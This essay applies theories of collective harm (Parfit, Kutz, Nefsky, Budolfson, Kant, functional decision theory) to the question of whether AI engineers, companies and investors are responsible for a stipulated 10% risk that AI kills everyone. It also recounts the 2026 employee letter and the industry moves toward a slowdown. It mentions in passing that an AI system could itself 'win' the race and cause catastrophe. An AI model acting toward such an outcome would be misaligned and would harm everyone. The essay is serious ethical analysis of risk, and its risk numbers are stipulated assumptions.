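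An act is a cause under this test if it belongs to a set of things that actually happened and that were together enough for the harm, but would not have been enough without the act. Each gunman's shot passes because it was enough on its own. The engineer's contribution passes because it reaches the threshold together with any 5,999 others, which would fall one short without it. All 10,000 engineers are therefore causes of the jump in risk, although none of them made a difference to it. An investor who bought new shares passes if her money was part of some combination of funding that was just enough.

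If a single press never turns a painless shock into a painful one, then no press is necessary to any set, and the test doesn't help with the Harmless Torturers. The test also identifies causes rather than wrongs. Parfit describes a traveller about to cross a desert. One man poisons his water bottle, another punctures it, and the traveller dies of thirst. Only the puncture passes the test, because nobody drank the poison. But if the second man knew about the poison and hoped that the traveller would find an oasis, Parfit thinks we would see him as trying to save a life.

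A company that joins the AI race to get ahead of reckless rivals claims to be like this second man. If its system then kills everyone, the company will have caused the catastrophe. Whether it was wrong to join depends on how likely joining was to prevent something worse, which the test doesn't measure.

### Intending to do one's part

The philosopher Christopher Kutz defines the group by what its members intend. If two people are building a sandcastle, one of them takes part by filling a bucket to wet the sand, but not by filling it to pour over the other's head. Kutz argues that anyone who means to do their part in a joint project shares authorship of what the group does, and is accountable for its consequences, whether or not they intended them. He applies this to a bombing raid in which no single bomber made a difference to the deaths.

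This account applies even though people who build AI intend to create the technology, not to cause a catastrophe. The engineer intends to do her part in building her company's next model, so she is accountable for what the model does, even if she very much wanted to avoid it.

But in the picnic example, Kutz thinks the friend at the car is accountable for the ruined flowers but did nothing wrong. The engineer, unlike him, can foresee the danger. Nefsky suggests, on Kutz's behalf, that people ought to stay out of a joint project if they expect it to do harm. She then asks why being one of a harm's many authors should make an act wrong if the act has no effect on the harm.

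The five companies compete and have no joint project. Kutz calls harms without a joint project "unstructured" and tries to cover them by appealing to a shared way of life. Without that extension, his account connects the engineer to the danger from her own company's models but not to the danger from the whole industry. An investor who buys new shares usually means to fund the company. Someone who buys existing shares may only hope to sell them at a higher price, so it is doubtful that she takes part in the company's project.

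Wieland shows how easily a person can fall outside such an account. Thousands of people stand beside a boulder on a cliff above a town, and a man whose sunlight it blocks offers them money to push it. One of them pushes for the money and doesn't care whether anyone joins in or whether the man gets his sunlight. The pusher doesn't seem to intend to do his part in anything, but he helps to kill the people below. An engineer who cares only about her salary is less likely to fall outside the account, because her employer pays her to advance the project and she has to aim at that to earn the money.

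### What counts as a part

Nefsky has two objections to accounts like Kutz's. In her version of the torture case, a torturer can earn $50 by turning the dial up one notch, and decides to do so only after realising that it won't add to the pain. It is hard to see how she could be intending to do her part in the torture. Second, an act seems to be part of a project only if it is useful to the project, so the account assumes that the act is useful, which is what the no-difference excuse denies.

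Kutz could reply that people can do their part in other ways, such as by expressing solidarity with the group. Nefsky's second objection is that the reason is then no longer connected to the outcome, since someone could express solidarity by wearing a T-shirt, just as they could express concern with a banner, and keep their pint of water.

The first objection is less damaging in the engineer's case than in the torturer's. Her work helps to build the model, which is the project she intends, and only its effect on the chance of catastrophe is in doubt. Kutz can therefore count her as a participant without assuming that she makes a catastrophe more likely. The second objection then becomes more serious. If the wrong lies in sharing her company's project, she could avoid it by resigning and publishing the same improvements for anyone to use, even though the danger might be just as great.

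### A quarter in the vending machine

In *Participation and Superfluity*, Wieland and van Oeveren (2020) propose an account that leaves intentions out, which Nefsky calls Simple Participation. The account distinguishes the outcome that matters, such as the men's thirst, from the underlying quantity that people add to, such as the water in the cart. A person takes part in causing the outcome just by adding to the quantity, as long as enough others add to it for the outcome to occur.

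In AI, the underlying quantity is presumably capability. Companies and engineers add to it, and so do investors whose money pays for more computers. It doesn't matter that the companies compete, or that someone works only for the salary. But an investor who buys existing shares adds almost nothing, and perhaps nothing.

Nefsky tests the account with a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. Two lost hikers are starving and have no money. One passer-by has a $5 bill, another has a $10 bill, and a third has a quarter. The first two should clearly put their money in, because $15 buys three bars. Adding the quarter makes $15.25, which still buys only three, and the quarter would be just as useless if only one of the others paid. Yet it would add to the money in the machine, so Simple Participation implies that its owner has a moral reason to put it in. Nefsky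 finds this as implausible as telling a passer-by with no money to hold the bars for a moment just to take part. She suspects that Simple Participation seems attractive in other cases only because people implicitly assume that each addition is useful.

In her other example, which involves harm, a villain is opening the locks on a canal to drown a man who can't swim, and you jump in to save him. Your body raises the water slightly, but not enough to hurt him. Under Simple Participation, you are still a member of the group that is drowning him. A safety researcher at an AI company may feel that she is like this rescuer. The comparison holds only if she knows that her work adds nothing dangerous, and nobody can stipulate that about research as Nefsky does about the swimmer.

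The account also has trouble explaining why the size of a contribution matters. Adding a drop to the water in the cart makes someone a participant just as adding a pint does, and Wieland and van Oeveren accept that a larger contribution does not make someone more of a participant. The company would then have no stronger reason to stop than an investor who bought $1 million of new shares. An engineer who cut her work to one day a year would still participate as fully as before, so the account would give her no reason to cut her hours.

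The necessary-element test handles the quarter better. The quarter doesn't buy another bar in any combination of payments, so under the test it isn't a cause of the hikers' meal. But this answer depends on whether the quarter could ever be useful, which is the question that participation accounts were supposed to avoid.

### A party that may spread a virus

No AI catastrophe has happened, so the engineer belongs at most to a group that might cause one. Wieland and van Oeveren originally thought that the reason against joining such a group was the same as the reason against joining one that had caused harm. Nefsky objected that, on that view, people would have a moral reason not to walk down a quiet street, because a stampede would crush people if the whole city walked down it at once.

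Wieland now thinks the reason grows stronger as the harm becomes more likely. His example is a party during the Covid pandemic. If enough people go, the virus will spread and overwhelm the hospitals. He compares what three views imply when the outbreak is certain, possible or ruled out.

| The outbreak | Expected difference | Helping | Wieland's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is certain | Reason to go and enjoy it | No reason to stay away | Strong reason to stay away |
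| May happen | Depends on the odds | Reason to stay away | Moderate reason to stay away |
| Won't happen | Reason to go and enjoy it | No reason to stay away | No reason to stay away |

Wieland argues that a person who knowingly joins a group shows indifference to the harm it may do, and that the more likely the harm is, the more indifference they show. The person doesn't have to want the harm, but they show no indifference if they couldn't have known about it. On this view, an engineer who accepts the 10% figure has some reason to leave, but a weaker one than if they thought a catastrophe was almost certain.

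Nefsky thinks this gets the order wrong. If a reliable machine were going to fill the water cart anyway, people would surely have less reason to give up their pints than if the men's relief depended on them. She suspects that Wieland is explaining why people shouldn't associate themselves with a harm that is coming anyway, which is a different question from how they can be required to prevent a harm that is still avoidable. Association with the harm is what troubles people about George, the chemist whose rival would take the weapons job if he didn't. Nefsky shares that worry, and thinks that even the last of the Harmless Torturers has some reason not to turn the dial.

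If Nefsky is right, participation matters most to people who have little else to worry about. An engineer might say that AI is going to kill everyone, so she may as well be well paid until then. She denies that she affects the outcome, but most people would still find her attitude repellent. Wieland can explain why, though he admits he has no further argument for someone who sees nothing wrong with it.

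### How closely the harm is tied to the act

Budolfson argues in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology* that duty-based ethics has much the same trouble with the excuse as theories that judge acts only by their results, though some people expect it to have less. If one purchase changes nothing on the farm, the shopper hasn't harmed an animal. She hasn't even benefited the farmer, because a purchase too small to affect the number of animals is also too small to affect his profits. The doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm as worse than merely foreseen harm, doesn't condemn her either, and it wouldn't condemn an AI engineer, since the engineer doesn't intend a catastrophe.

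A general duty to avoid complicity has the opposite fault of forbidding too much. It would rule out almost all shopping, because oil companies commit serious abuses and nearly everything in the shops arrives by vehicles that burn their fuel.

Budolfson proposes that the strength of the reason depends on how essential the harm is to the act. He measures this by how different the world would have to be for the act to succeed without the harm. He imagines a skin cream that manufacturers can only make by killing innocent people, one for every 100,000 bottles. A rival cream is made from harmless ingredients, but its suppliers and the oil companies behind it do as much harm in total. He thinks buying the first cream is worse, even if neither purchase makes a difference. Similarly, buying an avocado from a trade that criminals control need not be seriously wrong, because growing avocados doesn't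 require criminals, but it would be much worse if the trees had to be watered with human blood.

The *risk* of catastrophe may be essential to AI in this sense, if nobody yet knows how to build the most advanced systems without it. A catastrophe itself is not essential, since in the stipulated case AI development has a 90% chance of avoiding one, and the companies can profit only if their customers survive. Budolfson's discussion of medical knowledge from Nazi experiments suggests that what is essential can change with time. Scientists couldn't have gained that knowledge in 1942 without abusing people, but today they easily could, so he thinks the once-strong reason against using it is now weak. Working on dangerous AI might likewise be worse before anyone has found a safe method than after.

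If the danger comes mainly from companies' haste, it is much less essential to the technology, and a law or treaty could remove it. The investor could then compare herself to the avocado buyer, but the company couldn't, because it is the one acting in haste. Budolfson's argument is meant for shoppers at the end of a long supply chain, and he attributes the serious wrong to those who do the harm. An engineer who helps design the system is closer to the producer than to the shopper.

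### A risk that nobody agreed to

Parfit's original principle and the necessary-element test apply only to acts that have together done harm. If AI turns out to be safe, no one will have belonged to a harming group. That seems too lenient towards people who took a 10% risk of killing everyone and were lucky. A natural alternative is that the group has already wronged people by exposing them to the risk without their consent.

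Lack of consent alone can't make it wrong to impose a risk. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and if every risk needed unanimous consent, one objector could ground every aircraft. People put up with these risks largely because they are small, because most people share the benefits, and because voters have some control over the rules. A 10% chance of death is not small, and although many people might accept it for the sake of cures and wealth, others would refuse. It is hard to see what entitles a few companies to decide for them. Approval by elected governments would be a better substitute for consent than a company's own judgement, although it would still leave out people in other countries.

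The industry as a whole therefore seems to wrong people by imposing the risk, even if no catastrophe follows. But a year of the engineer's work adds only 1 in 2.5 million to each person's chance of dying. That is no larger than many risks people accept from strangers, so she can now argue that the risk she adds is negligible. If she is responsible only for that added risk, the case against her depends on the expected difference she makes, plus the objection that people didn't consent to the risk. Holding her responsible for the full 10% still requires something like Kutz's account to connect her with what the others do.

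Thinking about risk weakens both of Nefsky's objections. The engineer will almost certainly turn out to have made no difference to whether a catastrophe happens, but her work can still raise the chance of one. Unless a buffer or a replacement absorbs her contribution, it isn't useless in the way the quarter was. And she can't answer a complaint about the added risk by wearing a T-shirt, or by resigning and publishing the same code.

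Consent matters most when each of five companies is enough to produce the full 10% risk. Each company then makes an expected difference of zero, yet each is building something that would by itself put everyone's life at risk. A company that lacks permission to do this doesn't gain it because four others are also doing it without permission. It might still argue that its presence makes people safer, as a careful company's presence in a race can, but then it is claiming to make a difference.

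An engineer with a ready replacement is in a similar position on a smaller scale. If she takes the job, she knowingly helps her company expose people to a danger they haven't accepted, and her replacement's willingness to do the same doesn't mean those people have consented. An investor who buys new shares helps fund this, but one who buys existing shares does very little to impose the risk herself, though it may be distasteful that she hopes to profit from it.

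## What if everyone did that

According to the generalization argument, an act is wrong if the result would be bad if everyone in that position did it. This doesn't depend on how much difference an engineer makes or which group she belongs to. If the argument works, it counts equally against replaceable and irreplaceable engineers, and it applies to each of the five companies even when any one of them could produce the full risk alone.

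Colin Strang discussed the argument in a 1960 article, using voting as his example. If nobody voted, the result would be disastrous, so you ought to vote. He noticed that the argument applies to you only because you are entitled to vote, so it applies equally to everyone else who is.

According to Greene and Levinstein's *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides*, Marcus Singer (not Peter Singer) made the term "generalization" prominent. He built the generalization argument from two principles. The first is that if the results of everyone doing something would be disastrous, then not everyone ought to do it. The second, as stated in *The Generalization Argument Defended*, is that if not everyone ought to do something, then nobody ought to do it without adequate justification.

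In the stipulated case, 10,000 people working on AI produce a 10% chance of killing everyone, so each of them needs a justification. "Someone else would do it anyway" doesn't seem adequate, because all 10,000 could say it, and if they all acted on it, the danger would be the same.

### Farmers and dentists

The argument seems to condemn harmless choices too. *What If Everyone Did That?* (Salomon 2025) discusses an example from Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky in which a farmer, Dalrymple, wants to become a dentist. If everyone gave up farming there would be a famine, but she plainly does nothing wrong. She can answer that not everyone will give up farming. Throckmorton, who is about to take a short cut across a newly seeded lawn, could also answer that not everyone will do the same, but that answer sounds much worse.

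Singer himself dealt with this problem by setting the argument aside when it would be disastrous both if everyone did something and if nobody did. For example, it would be disastrous if everyone only farmed, but also if nobody farmed, so neither fact shows what one person should do. An AI company could try this reply, since if nobody ever built advanced AI, people would keep dying of diseases it might have cured. But that is an argument against never building it, and does little to counter a proposal to wait until it is safer.

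Salomon instead asks what would happen if everyone acted this way *in the same circumstances*. If many of Dalrymple's neighbours love farming, everyone can follow their dreams and there will still be food. If they all hate it and stay only because someone has to, her departure is unfair to them. This test works if her act is described as "following her dream", but if it is described as "becoming a dentist", everyone doing the same would cause a famine in both villages. Salomon thinks there is a principled way to choose the description.

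An engineer can likewise describe her job in different ways. The danger would be great if everyone took a job making AI more capable, but very small if everyone at AI companies did safety research, which may be how she describes her job. Nefsky's account of helping had a similar problem with how to classify an act.

### Lyons and the full description

David Lyons argued in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965) that asking "What if everyone did that?" is redundant once the act's description includes everything relevant, including what others do, because the answer always agrees with an ordinary count of the act's consequences. Suppose a lawn can survive 100 crossings a day and only 20 people cross it. Each person's act is then "crossing while 19 others do". If everyone in that position does it, 20 people cross and the grass survives, so both methods permit the crossing.

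Asking what would happen if every company stopped and asking what would happen if one did don't obviously give the same answer about the five companies. Each company's act is "building while four others build". If all five stopped, 800 million expected deaths would be avoided, but if only one stopped, none would be. Lyons could make the answers match only by crediting each company with an equal share of what they do together. Parfit rejected that kind of division in *Reasons and Persons*, because it can credit a rescuer with saving lives that would have been saved without him. Without equal shares, the generalization argument still adds something when a harm is overdetermined, but its defenders then need to explain why the fifth company should act as if the other four would stop when it knows they won't.

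### Rules and maxims

Rule consequentialists judge acts by a code of rules, and judge the code by what would happen if people generally accepted it. In Brad Hooker's version, the best code is the one with the highest expected value if about 90% of each new generation accepted it. The rules concern what people may *feel free* to do. If everyone felt free to become a dentist, most people still wouldn't, so the code permits Dalrymple to go.

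Hooker doesn't assume 100% acceptance of a moral code because a code for a world without wrongdoers would need no rules for dealing with them. Greene and Levinstein report that Hooker himself worried about where to set the level. Other philosophers have suggested averaging over every level of acceptance, or using the level at which each code does best. Greene and Levinstein object that these fixes no longer address the original question. A voter who wonders what would happen if everyone stayed at home isn't asking what to teach the next generation, and neither is an AI engineer, whose field may change completely before that generation leaves school.

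Immanuel Kant asked whether a person could will that everyone act on her maxim, the principle behind her act. Someone who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it can't will this, because if everyone made such promises, nobody would believe them. Dalrymple passes this test, since everyone could take up the trade that suits them.

The maxim behind the no-difference excuse is hard to judge by asking what would happen if everyone followed it. Suppose every company acts on the maxim "I will build this if others are going to build it anyway". They might all build because each expects the others to, or none might build. Both outcomes are consistent with the maxim, so willing that everyone follow it doesn't determine which outcome a company is choosing.

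Salomon also thinks the question exposes people who make exceptions of themselves. A litterer relies on her neighbours to keep the street clean. But if nobody has yet given up cars that burn a lot of petrol, someone who drives one isn't relying on anyone else's restraint. By the same reasoning, an engineer who joins an AI company while every company is racing isn't taking unfair advantage of anyone. She would be if the other companies had paused and hers had secretly carried on.

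*The true function of the generalization argument* (1970) claims that asking "What if everyone did that?" is effective only against people who break the rules of an existing institution. If so, the question is a good argument for keeping an agreement to slow down, but a poor one for stopping alone before there is an agreement.

### When only the cautious stop

A developer or researcher who stops while others continue can make things worse. Philosophers call this the ideal world problem. If everyone were a pacifist there would be no violence, but it doesn't follow that people should refuse to defend themselves when attacked.

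Suppose two of the five AI companies are careful and three are reckless. The table compares two ways a catastrophe might happen. In one, each company has an independent chance of causing it, 1% for a careful company and 2.8% for a reckless one. In the other, somebody is certain to build superintelligence, each company still building is equally likely to be first, and the first system alone determines the outcome. That system has a 4% chance of killing everyone if a careful company built it and a 14% chance if a reckless one did.

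| Who builds | Risk if companies fail independently | Risk if the first system decides |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 10% | 10% |
| Only the three reckless companies | 8.2% | 14% |
| Only the two careful companies | 2% | 4% |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |

The outcome is best in both columns if everyone stops. But if only the careful companies stop and the first system determines the outcome, the risk rises by 4 percentage points, or 320 million more expected deaths. Their stopping would reduce the risk only if the reckless companies cut their own risk from 14% to below 10%, which might happen if the race became less frantic.

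Hooker proposes judging rules by their effects when 90% of people accept them, but a rule that passes this test can still require people to do harm when few others comply. Salomon describes a world in which charities would end poverty if 90% of comfortable people gave, but would do more harm than good if fewer did. A rule chosen because it works at 90% would require people to donate even when hardly anyone else does. Salomon notes that one could construct a similar case for any other percentage.

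A better rule might be "stop if the others stop, and otherwise build as safely as you can". This is sensible, but imagining that everyone follows it can't show why. Parfit described an absurd rule for pacifists, which was never to use violence unless someone else does first, and then to kill as many people as possible. If everyone accepted it, nobody would be violent. Likewise, "stop if the others stop, and otherwise race as recklessly as you can" gives the same result as the sensible rule in a world where everyone stops. Deciding what a contributor should do when others don't stop requires estimates like those in the table.

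### Fifty people who decide alike

There may be a more literal reason to ask what others would do. Suppose an engineer is one of 50 people with similar training and worries who are all deciding this month whether to work for an AI company. She can't influence the others, but they reason so much like her that they will probably make the same choice.

Greene and Levinstein illustrate the issue with the example of Aomame, who plays a game against her psychological twin in another room. Each gets $5 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $10 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory evaluates Aomame's choice only by what it causes. She can't affect her twin's choice, and defecting pays her more whatever the twin does, so the theory recommends defecting. Her twin reasons the same way, and both end up with $1. Evidential decision theory recommends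 cooperating, because her cooperation is evidence that her twin will cooperate too.

Treating a choice as evidence can mislead, though. If a gene both protects people from kidney disease and makes them take vitamins, taking vitamins is a sign of health but doesn't improve it. Someone following evidential decision theory might take the vitamins anyway. Similarly, if engineers tend to leave their jobs only when AI is especially dangerous, an engineer following the theory might stay because leaving would be evidence of that danger.

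Functional decision theory is meant to avoid both problems. Under it, she considers what would happen if her decision procedure gave a different answer wherever someone uses it, so she takes into account her twin's choice but not the gene. Greene and Levinstein combine the theory with consequentialism. They don't specify how similar two people must be for their choices to count as linked. They regard this as useful flexibility, but it means the verdict can depend on how much similarity the theorist requires.

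A year of the engineer's work adds 3,200 expected deaths before any discount for replacement. If all 50 decide exactly as she does, a theory that counts every linked choice gives

50 × 3,200 = 160,000 expected deaths.

If her taking the job makes each of the other 49 only 20 percentage points more likely to take one, the figure is about 35,000.

These larger numbers matter less than they seem to, because if the 50 decide together, their 50 careers count as well, and the harm per career is still 3,200 expected deaths. Correlation changes the verdict when the effects of individual choices don't simply add up. Suppose companies can replace up to 40 people who refuse to work for them. One refusal then prevents no deaths, but 50 refusals leave ten jobs empty and prevent 32,000 expected deaths, or 640 per refusal. Counting linked choices together therefore weakens the excuse most in cases of buffers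 and replacement, where it is otherwise strongest.

If she already knows what the other 49 have decided, her choice gives her no further evidence about theirs, so under evidential decision theory only the effect of her own choice counts, though under functional decision theory the effects of the others' choices may still count too.

### Companies that would race regardless

Carlsmith considers whether this kind of reasoning obliges Anthropic to shut down alone, on the grounds that it would want every company to do the same. He thinks it doesn't, because some actors in the race say they will continue whatever anyone else does, so their choices aren't linked to Anthropic's in the way the reasoning requires. He adds that some decision theories might still recommend the policy those actors would choose if they had better views, but he finds that less natural.

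His point makes the group smaller but doesn't eliminate it. If three of five companies reason alike and the other two would race regardless, the three should compare the risk if all five build with the risk if only those two do. A partial stop lowers the risk in the table's first column and raises it in the second. So whether the three should stop depends on how dangerous the other two would be on their own, not just on the fact that they would keep racing.

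It is also hard to tell a company that is determined to race from one that races only because it thinks its rivals are determined to. If all five companies reason "the others won't stop, so neither will we", their choices are closely linked, and each is wrong to think the others are determined to race. Companies' public promises, and whether they keep them, are some evidence of which kind they are.

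The point is a weaker excuse for an engineer than for a company. Her choice is linked to those of other worried engineers, some of whom work for the companies most determined to race. An executive who would never slow down voluntarily may have to if enough of his staff refuse to do the work.

### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Scientists have tried before to coordinate their refusals. In early 1939, soon after the discovery that uranium atoms can split, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard saw that a chain reaction might make a bomb possible. He feared that Germany would build one, so he asked the few groups studying the question to stop publishing their results. Enrico Fermi disliked the idea but went along with it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris did not, and in March it reported that splitting uranium releases the extra neutrons a chain reaction needs. When Szilard's allies pressed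 the group to hold back its next result, it replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because news of related American work had already reached the press. Both the Paris group and the Americans published in April.

A secret needs everyone's cooperation, so one refusal defeated the plan. The French also gave a version of the no-difference excuse, since their own silence seemed pointless if the news was already out. That summer Szilard helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, and soon he was working to keep America from falling behind.

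Secrecy worked better in 1940. The war had made the danger obvious, and American journals began sending papers on uranium to a committee before printing them. Physicists no longer had to trust every rival laboratory, because a few editors could hold a paper back. Fermi's group also withheld a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor, while German physicists wrongly rejected graphite and relied on scarce heavy water. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them. The secrecy slowed the spread of results without stopping the American bomb.

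### The letter of July 2026

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Zhao had just signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies.

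The letter appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). A plain-text copy of the list by akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows that 267 of them, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. The count later reached 1,324, according to Simon Willison.

The letter says that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and its signers didn't promise to stop working. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks this careful wording is why so many people could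 sign. He reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the letter plays down the danger. Soares argues that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz also reproduces a rough count suggesting that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed, with senior people overrepresented. So the letter shows that many influential insiders want the option of slowing down, but not that most employees do.

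Axios called the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, the game Aomame plays with her twin, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. That may be too gloomy, because the winner may be the AI itself, as TIME's essay pointed out, in which case a company gains nothing by winning. A company that believes this would rather stop if the others stop, and races only because it doubts that they will. Such companies need a reliable way to check on one another. In a true prisoner's dilemma they would also need penalties, since each would want to cheat even if it were sure the others wouldn't.

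### From September to December

The companies' leaders made the next attempt, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned about the threat to humanity (Huamani and Chan, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion*, 2026). Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, and Elon Musk also backed Amodei. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

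The timing doesn't prove that Coxon's resignation caused any of this, because pressure had been building all summer. But a public resignation does more than remove one person's work. If his departure made an agreement even slightly more likely, that could easily matter more than the absence of a replaceable employee.

Agreeing in public was easier than acting on the agreement. Huamani and Chan list competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, reported that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

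On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, proposing a law. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) says the law would require risk assessments and independent testing, and would let a regulator ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass people, which would rise as companies proved their safeguards. They didn't say what role governments should play or what would happen to companies that broke the rules, according to UA.News' Chinese edition.

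Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though smaller experiments continued. If the whole industry had waited six weeks, and an extra year of preparation removes one percentage point of risk, the delay would have prevented

(6/52) × 0.01 × 8 billion ≈ 9.2 million expected deaths.

Anthropic was the only company that waited. If its rivals' progress cancelled 90% of the benefit, about 920,000 would remain, as many as an average engineer adds in nearly 300 years. The delay could instead have done harm if it let a more reckless company get ahead.

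An agreement between companies to slow down might also break antitrust law, which can forbid competitors from jointly deciding to produce less. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Amodei concludes that only legislation can bind everyone. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because large companies can afford the cost of compliance and start-ups can't. That is a reason to apply the rules only to the most powerful models. Amodei says he intends to do this, but he hasn't said where he would set the threshold. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, doesn't think the industry needs to slow down.

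### A duty to propose and to join

Kahn (2023) argues in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* that people who contribute to this kind of harm have two duties. The main one is to work towards institutions that can prevent the harm reliably and fairly. The other is to refrain from contributing when the harm is close, institutions will come too late, and restraint could still help prevent it. Other considerations can outweigh either duty.

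The main duty in Kahn's account still holds when refusing alone achieves little. If an engineer quits, her company may hire someone else, but a petition can take any number of signatures, so hers doesn't displace anyone else's. The usual reasons one refusal fails, such as replacement by another engineer and competition from reckless rivals, are also reasons to want an agreement that covers everyone.

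Someone could also use the no-difference excuse for not signing the letter, since one signature among 1,134 seems to change nothing. Suppose the letter raised the chance of a working agreement by one percentage point, and that such an agreement would halve the 10% risk. The letter would save 4 million lives in expectation, or about 3,500 for each signature at launch. An extra signature might add far less than this average, because newspapers would have written "more than 1,100" either way. Even a tenth of the average would be 350 lives for a few minutes' effort. Signing may have other drawbacks, as the number of anonymous signatures suggests, but they are probably smaller than those of giving up a career.

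However, signing doesn't make it permissible to stay in the job. The engineer can sign and then leave, although her signature may have more influence while she still works there. She could also join the 49 others who reason as she does in pledging to leave if at least 45 of them agree. She loses nothing if too few join, and if enough do, the companies that could replace 40 people will be short of staff.

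A company has more power than a single researcher to propose an agreement, and more opportunity to use the proposal as an excuse for racing ahead. Salomon imagines a fishing village where everyone uses small nets to protect the stock, until one fisherman buys a trawler, planning to share the profits. Salomon thinks this is unfair, even if the good it does might outweigh the unfairness. A company that asks its rivals for restraint while racing ahead is open to the same complaint. It can answer by stating exactly what its rivals would have to do for it to stop, and by letting outsiders check that it keeps its word.

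An investor can refuse to buy new shares, or buy them and press the company to make such a pledge. Anthropic's stock market launch in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion, so $1 million would have bought less than a millionth of the company. A vote that small will almost certainly not decide anything alone, but it can be combined with other investors' votes, as signatures can.
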